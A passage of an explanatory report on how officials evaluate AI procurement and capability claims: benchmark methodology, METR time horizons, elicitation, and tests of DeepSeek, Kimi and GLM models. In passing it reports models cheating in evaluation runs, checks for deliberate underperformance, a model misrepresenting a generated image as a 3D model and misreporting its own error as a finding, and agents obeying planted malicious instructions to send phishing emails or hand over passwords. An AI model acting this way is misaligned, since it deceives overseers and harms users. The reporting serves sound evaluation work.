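FEMA officials told the vendor about the problem with dwellings but kept no record of doing so. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months, and colleagues using the same contract elsewhere in the country had no easy way to learn of the weakness. In February 2026 the department said it had retired the system. VA also kept no record of what it had learned from the suicide-prevention software, although it has several other AI purchases with the same aim.

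OMB wants agencies to share such knowledge, including contract clauses that worked, through an online repository that GSA was to build. Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA told GAO they were not ready to contribute because their policies did not require anyone to collect lessons. The CIA kept its experience with Montgomery from the Pentagon partly out of secrecy, but these agencies had no such reason. Officials at all the agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

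GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies so that officials must collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. GAO's web page for the audit lists all four recommendations as open, which means GAO has not yet confirmed any action, though an agency may have acted.

GSA has since strengthened the government's position after a sale. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause, effective from 19 October, that lets the government run its own automated tests of a language model for truthfulness, safety and bias, and suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must report within seven days any change that makes the model's performance or truthfulness materially worse. An agency with the staff to run its own tests could catch a decline that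 the contractor had missed or withheld, but other agencies will depend on the contractor's report.

### Two drones and their test results

GAO did not compare vendors' claims with test results, but reporters have done so for some military products. Anduril, an American defence technology company, had described its Altius drone as ready for battle, and its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* drew on an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that November. One Altius fell 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second spiralled down in a separate test. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to another $50 million worth of the drones.

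Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights. Reuters could not find out how many had failed. The overall failure rate matters more than the crashes themselves, because two in three attempts would be damning but two in several hundred might be excellent for a new drone. An official could not easily ask other customers either, since Ukraine's armed forces treat weapons' performance as secret and Taiwan's army, which had received 131 Anduril drones that year, declined to comment. The British defence ministry did say that Ukraine's navy was satisfied with its Altius drones. Even very senior buyers had doubts they could not settle from a distance. Semafor relayed a report that the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, had wondered aloud whether Anduril was a real company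 or only made "toys".

The second case concerns AI more directly than a crash does. Helsing, a German company, supplies Ukraine with attack drones, including one called the HX-2. The drones were supposed to use AI to steer in mid-flight, guide the final approach and recognise targets. According to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, which Bloomberg saw and the Kyiv Post described, they lacked the components needed for all three. Only a quarter of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper of that name, adds that, according to a Ukrainian document, the drone hit its target in 5 of 14 cases and most of the misses were unrelated to Russian air defences. With so few flights, a drone with a true hit rate anywhere from about 15% to 60% could plausibly have produced that result. The missing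 components are stronger evidence, because a buyer can check whether they are there by inspecting the drone.

Helsing disputed the reports, saying that the front-line tests had succeeded and that Ukraine was ordering more HX-2s (Chomsky, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). In January, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that the German members of parliament who oversee defence spending saw no risk to the country's own planned purchase. By July, Ukrainian soldiers were using the HX-2 at the front, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

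Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the HX-2 and a rival German drone passed live-fire trials in November 2026. Those trials don't refute the earlier results, since Helsing had had a year to make repairs. Germany has also bought cautiously. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), its firm orders cover only qualification, the process of proving that the drones meet its requirements, and orders for mass production have to wait for the outcome.

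### The cost of waiting

Vendors reply that products improve through failures in testing, and that a buyer who waits for perfection leaves soldiers with nothing. Anduril admits that it fails "a lot". Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's view that an 85 percent solution today is "infinitely better" than a perfect one that comes too late. This is a fair defence of using imperfect equipment in a war, but it does not excuse telling a customer that the equipment is further along than it is. A commander needs to know that a drone often fails in order to plan for it, for example by sending three.

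Reformers inside the government make a similar case about civilian purchases. When the White House (2025) announced OMB's new policies, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. Senior VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that by then the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. Several generations of frontier models can come out in two years, so a careful evaluation at the start may describe a product that is obsolete by the time the contract is awarded.

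But the VA leaders attributed the delay to market research requirements and a contract approval process that can take up to a year, and did not mention testing. An agency could shorten both steps and still test the product. Maven's managers now give several vendors small contracts and test what they deliver before committing to a large contract. FEMA's experience with its planning tool suggests that slow procedures can lead to less testing. Its officials could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, whose terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

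## Benchmark scores in company announcements

An official who hears about a new frontier model in a briefing usually gets a benchmark score, often next to a rival's lower one, rather than the trial a ministry can insist on when it buys software. OpenAI's 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles; and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. These scores are at or near the maximum, but an official cannot tell from them how the testers got them or what the model would do with a different task.

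### How testers make a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one well-known set of results. Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, first connect a model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They test this setup on a small practice set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure a model's output. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model cheated and check that the token limit was high enough. The process takes at least a week or two.

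Each step involves choices that can change the score, starting with which tasks to include. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on that index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. An agency that wanted help with code would have done better with the model that came second overall. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, built their benchmark from fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and trading, and deliberately left out government.

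Test questions can also leak into the text that developers train models on. A model can then score well from memory, like the product that had memorised the sample photographs of damaged houses. One way to check for this is to write new questions of the same kind. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, did this for GDPval, a public benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations.

| Model | Public benchmark | Mercor's extension |
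|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

All five models do worse on the extension, which could mean that they had seen the public tasks or that Mercor's tasks are harder. The change in ranking is more suspicious, because the model that came last on the public tasks came first on Mercor's, and harder tasks alone would not obviously cause that. However, Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are no longer useful.

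A score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks, 63 runs in all. It succeeded in 92% of the runs and solved 95% of the tasks at least once, and a company could accurately report either number. Toloka, another data vendor, counts a task as solved only if all five runs succeed. The earlier Fable 5 scored 57.8% under that rule, though on Toloka's own set of tasks, not the same 21. Partial credit can make a larger difference. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of long office projects in which Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

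More computing usually raises a model's score, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing was used. For one test of computer use, OpenAI reported the time per task alongside the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 chart was less even-handed, because it showed the new model, tested with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, beside older models tested in less favourable conditions. Using the adapter may well be fair if the product normally works that way, but the chart then exaggerates how much better the new model is.

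Even specialists often can't tell whether a benchmark is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on Epoch AI's latest reviews of other people's benchmarks. The reviewers verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take for their licence, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. LawNext (2023) reported that two legal scholars had run the test with Casetext, a company that had just launched a legal assistant powered by GPT-4. A good result would help Casetext sell that product.

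*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) investigates the source of the top-10% claim. OpenAI's technical report cited no source for it, although it cited sources for the other exams. The scholars who ran the test had mentioned a percentile only in a footnote, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The most likely source was an unofficial chart from Illinois for the February 2019 exam.

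Most people who sit the bar exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. Martínez compared GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 with Illinois candidates from both sittings, and found that it was 34 points above the typical February candidate but only 16 above the typical July candidate.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
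|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeating the exam | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row comes closest to a comparison with practising lawyers, and the essays are the part of the exam closest to their work. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays. The scholars who ran the original test rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The figures for the last two groups are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that their scores followed a bell curve.

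GPT-4 was a real improvement on its predecessor, which would have placed below the 10th percentile on the chart that put GPT-4 near the 90th. An official in 2023 would have been right to conclude that AI was getting better at law very quickly, but wrong to conclude that it could outdo nine lawyers in ten. Frontier models now far exceed the level the exam requires, and testers give them whole work projects instead.

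### OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. No earlier model had managed more than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

The scores differed because OpenAI had used a very large computing budget in December, the model it released was a different version tuned for everyday use, and Epoch AI tested that version on a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch AI later found. So the company had not invented its result, but someone who heard "25%" in a briefing would naturally have assumed that the product customers were going to get could score that high.

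OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI held some problems back to check for this. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Training on the answers would probably have raised the released model's score too, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between 25% and 10%. The arrangement is still bad for officials who want to rely on the score, because a developer should not have the answers to a test whose results it advertises.

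Such company results reached an official paper before outsiders could check them properly. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, appeared in January 2025 with a late note by its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the early test results OpenAI had shared for o3. The note highlighted a large jump in ability, which later models confirmed. Less than two years after the o3 announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reported (OpenAI rounds it to 98%), on the hardest version of FrontierMath, whose problems are harder than the ones o3 faced. An official who had dismissed o3's 25% as hype because Epoch AI got 10% would have been badly unprepared for this.

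### METR's time horizon

Benchmark percentages stop being useful once models score close to 100%, and even lower scores have no obvious unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, proposed measuring ability in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

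To find a model's horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks while being timed, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the time that a task takes a human, h the model's horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b). The chance is one half when t equals h. With a horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 1, for example, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

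A 12-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly technical, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and the people whose times are used start without context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Journalists also describe growth in task length as growth in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

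The length of the tasks was doubling at about that rate, but this doesn't mean that the AIs' ability was doubling too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

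METR's time-horizon estimates for the best models are very uncertain. In early 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its existing tasks included too few long ones. METR (2026) had reported in January that it had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.6, so 12 hours is now out of date for the best of them.

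The horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would reduce 12 hours to about 8. The same curves would raise the models' 80% horizons, at most doubling them. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that so few of the original tasks took a human around two to four hours that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon just by training it on cybersecurity contests.

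The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR treated the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An official would do better to ask how fast the horizon is growing than whether a particular model has reached 10 hours or 20.

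Officials have used the METR chart, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Many readers infer from it that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes this. Evidence from inside the companies supports the sceptics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are not METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but the choice of curve is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

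People have also underestimated how fast the chart would rise. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By late February, METR had already published an estimate of about half that for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

METR rebuilt the test in November, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, with a focus on AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, however, its staff found none of them useful. The best recent models were "borderline above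 the bar" on that task, while those a year earlier were clearly below it.

### Two models that tie on an index

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand in the November 2026 round against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six met the standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

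*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in the October round, each meeting 65% of the items on a checklist. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes, because the items the models missed were often the ones that mattered. For example, Fable 5.1 studied Epoch AI's house style and then produced a graphic too crowded to read. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Benchmarks tend to favour tasks a computer can grade, so an index made from them will overstate how much of a job a model can take over.

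Some of the failure comes from how the study's tasks were chosen. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the remaining ones however much they improve. The study also covers only a few kinds of work at one research organisation. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, so two careful comparisons published in the same month differ on which model is better. An agency choosing between the two models would learn more from trying both on its own work.

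Hand grading is slow, and companies would like models to do it. But the models in Hong's study preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a failure that a hurried grader could miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture of a bathroom design along with a malformed 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and did not show the model.

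### Twenty steps and ten attempts

Even an accurate score can mislead an official who does not know how the model will be used. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. An agency that bought the model because of its 95% score would see it fail on most of these jobs.

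A model that succeeds at a task in only 30% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. That model is too unreliable for processing benefit claims, but a hacker who can keep trying without being noticed can use it. This is why the number of attempts matters in tests such as AISI's of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

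Both calculations assume that each step or attempt is independent of the others, which is often wrong in practice. A model that corrects half its errors is effectively 97.5% reliable per step and finishes the 20-step job about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts can help less than the arithmetic suggests, because a model may fail at the same task every time. METR found this with GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, and in ten attempts it would solve only about 67% of all the tasks at least once. If the attempts were independent, it would solve 99.9%. An official therefore needs to know how the successes were spread across the tasks as well as how many there were.

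### Why weak tests understate danger

A model's score on a test for a dangerous ability depends on elicitation, meaning how the testers prompt and run the model, and somebody else may get more out of it than they did. Even in the bar exam case, Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Differences in elicitation also partly explain why o3 had two different FrontierMath scores, 10% and 25%. An official worried about what a well-funded user could do needed to know the higher score, even though the lower one was what a customer needed.

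Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 30% of attempts with good tools but in only 5% with poor ones. Testers who make ten attempts with poor tools will see no successes about 60% of the time. They would truthfully report ten failures, and a reader could easily conclude that the model is harmless. With good tools, all ten attempts would fail only about 3% of the time.

Companies have strong reasons to get the best out of a model for a launch chart. They have weaker reasons to do so in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a high score may bring restrictions, although a company that wants to be trusted on safety has reason to try hard there too. Testers can also easily understate a model's abilities by accident. In Epoch AI's October study, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then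 reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Outside testers work under limits that make this problem worse. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for capability tests before the model's release in September 2026, and it used five tasks. Attackers have no such deadline once a model is public. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

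A capable model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how its staff checked GPT-5 for this by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. They concluded that it was probably not holding back, and they caught it cheating in many runs. Although the evaluation was independent, it relied partly on information from the developer. The staff sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading, and the answers raised their confidence.

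## DeepSeek in January 2025: judging a rival country's AI from headlines

American officials who doubt a test result can send OpenAI or Anthropic a list of questions, but they could hardly do that with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models V3 and R1 alarmed Washington in January 2025. They learned about the models from DeepSeek's technical reports, its American rivals and the news. The news coverage focused on cost, since DeepSeek had apparently trained a model as good as OpenAI's for less than $6 million.

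DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024 as a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January it released R1, which reasons at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run them on their own computers. A government with enough chips could therefore test R1 without asking DeepSeek.

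### What the $5.6 million covered

The number comes from a table near the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
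|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, and pre-training took about 54 days. According to the report, the total cost covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Because the total is based on chip rent, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, for example, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million.

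The total also excludes R1, the model that caused the alarm. In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, which doesn't include the cost of first building V3.

The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and the amount of text DeepSeek reported, and predicted about 2.5 million hours. The same calculation gave a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing, so the famous dollar figure depends heavily on the price DeepSeek chose. Outsiders can check the model's size from the published weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the amount of text.

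Comparisons with American models caused more confusion than the number did. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean they cost about $280 million each. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If he meant $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Nobody outside Anthropic can check his figure, and he had an interest in making DeepSeek look less remarkable, but he was at least comparing one model's training with another's.

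### Alarm and dismissal

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, as investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. DeepSeek had published its cost table a month earlier, and the fall in Nvidia's shares gave officials no further evidence that the cost figure was right.

President Trump said the same day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also thought cheaper AI could be a good thing. Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, later called DeepSeek a "jarring moment" for her company and the government. The Washington Times (2025) reported her account of a briefing OpenAI gave before releasing its first reasoning model. OpenAI staff told senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department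 of Energy, that they believed the company was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek caught up about five months later.

OpenAI's forecast was therefore accurate, but the first company to catch up was Chinese, which Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected. Officials who heard "four to six months" had been given a correct number, but any who pictured Google or Anthropic behind OpenAI had made that assumption themselves.

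Other officials accused DeepSeek of cheating. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as Just Security recounts. Howard Lutnick told senators at his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and got around the chip controls. The leaders of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the White House to consider restricting more of Nvidia's chips.

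Sacks and Lutnick may have been right about the copying, but their accusations only explained how DeepSeek might have got its abilities. They gave no reason to doubt that it had them, since a copied model still works. The alarmed reading was flawed because the low cost of renting chips for one training run doesn't mean that the American lead is gone. American companies could read DeepSeek's reports too and make their own training cheaper.

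On 4 February, Australia's government banned DeepSeek's products from official devices on the advice of its security agencies. It only had to decide whether it trusted a Chinese company with official data, not what V3 cost or how it compared with GPT-4o.

The companies that commented had a lot at stake. Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement", said that running such models would take many of its chips, and described DeepSeek's computing as compliant with export controls. This reassured investors and gave officials less reason to tighten the controls. Amodei argued that DeepSeek made export controls more important, and his company, Anthropic, would benefit if Chinese rivals were short of chips. OpenAI gained from the accusation that DeepSeek had copied its work, because it made OpenAI's research look like the real source of R1's abilities. Each company's argument could be sound,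 but officials who heard only one would have come away with very different policies depending on which one they heard.

News coverage was a good way for a desk officer to learn of DeepSeek's progress, but a poor way to assess it. Reporters were right that a Chinese laboratory had caught up with o1 within months, and they spread this faster than any official report could have. To understand the cost, the officer would have done better to spend ten minutes with the technical report, which is free and explains what the cost figure excludes in the same passage as the figure.

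### CAISI's first evaluation

The US government published its own test results on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1 came out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

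DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, some of these agents sent phishing emails or handed over passwords.

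Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The scores support him in some subjects but not in others. In December, CAISI published a comparison that added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Test | Best American model tested | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
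| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 66.7% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 75.0% |

DeepSeek trailed far behind in hacking but by only about one point in general knowledge. V3.1 also did better at software repairs than OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, which scored 42.6%. Someone choosing a free model for office programming had little reason to think American AI dominated. By the time CAISI reported, DeepSeek had more than doubled R1's score on software repairs, which shows how results can go out of date when evaluation is slow.

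### Two months behind or eight

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. DeepSeek had reported benchmarks on which V4 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones. On one mathematics contest, V4 scored 96%, two points above Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%.

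CAISI combined the benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 should therefore solve about 75% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving, and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But the eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave five subjects equal weight, so the single abstract reasoning benchmark, on which V4 did badly, counted as much as three mathematics contests combined. V4 and Opus 4.6 were nearly level on those contests. CAISI also used statistics to estimate part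 of V4's hacking score because it had run only some of the tasks.

The same month, a Newsday story quoted a Stanford University report that described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". An official could find credible support for no gap, a two-month gap or an eight-month gap, depending on which tests they relied on.

CAISI's finding on cost also changed. V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. List prices alone would not have shown which model cost less to use, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for input text but less for output text.

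### Testing a claim within a week

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The British and American testing offices responded a week later with the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

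Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76%. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

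K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore find K3 closer in ability to the public version of a stronger American model than it was in the tests.

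CAISI also published hacking results for two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. These and other estimates give a range for how far open-weight models trail.

| Model | Source of the estimate | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, building working attacks | 5 months |
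| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to American models released the previous December and February. The GLM-5.2 rows compare these release dates. UK AISI puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. CAISI's tests partly support their finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which is a weaker claim than saying it matches Mythos Preview.

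In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited the comparison with Mythos Preview and concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, and its result fits the old assumption of a six-month gap. The committees' claim that the gap is unsafe is easier to defend than their claim that it has shrunk. Even six months may not be enough time for defenders to repair their systems, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

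### Distillation as an explanation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly do this, and the V3 report describes distilling reasoning skills from DeepSeek's own R1 series into V3. American companies object when a rival trains on their models' answers without permission, a practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

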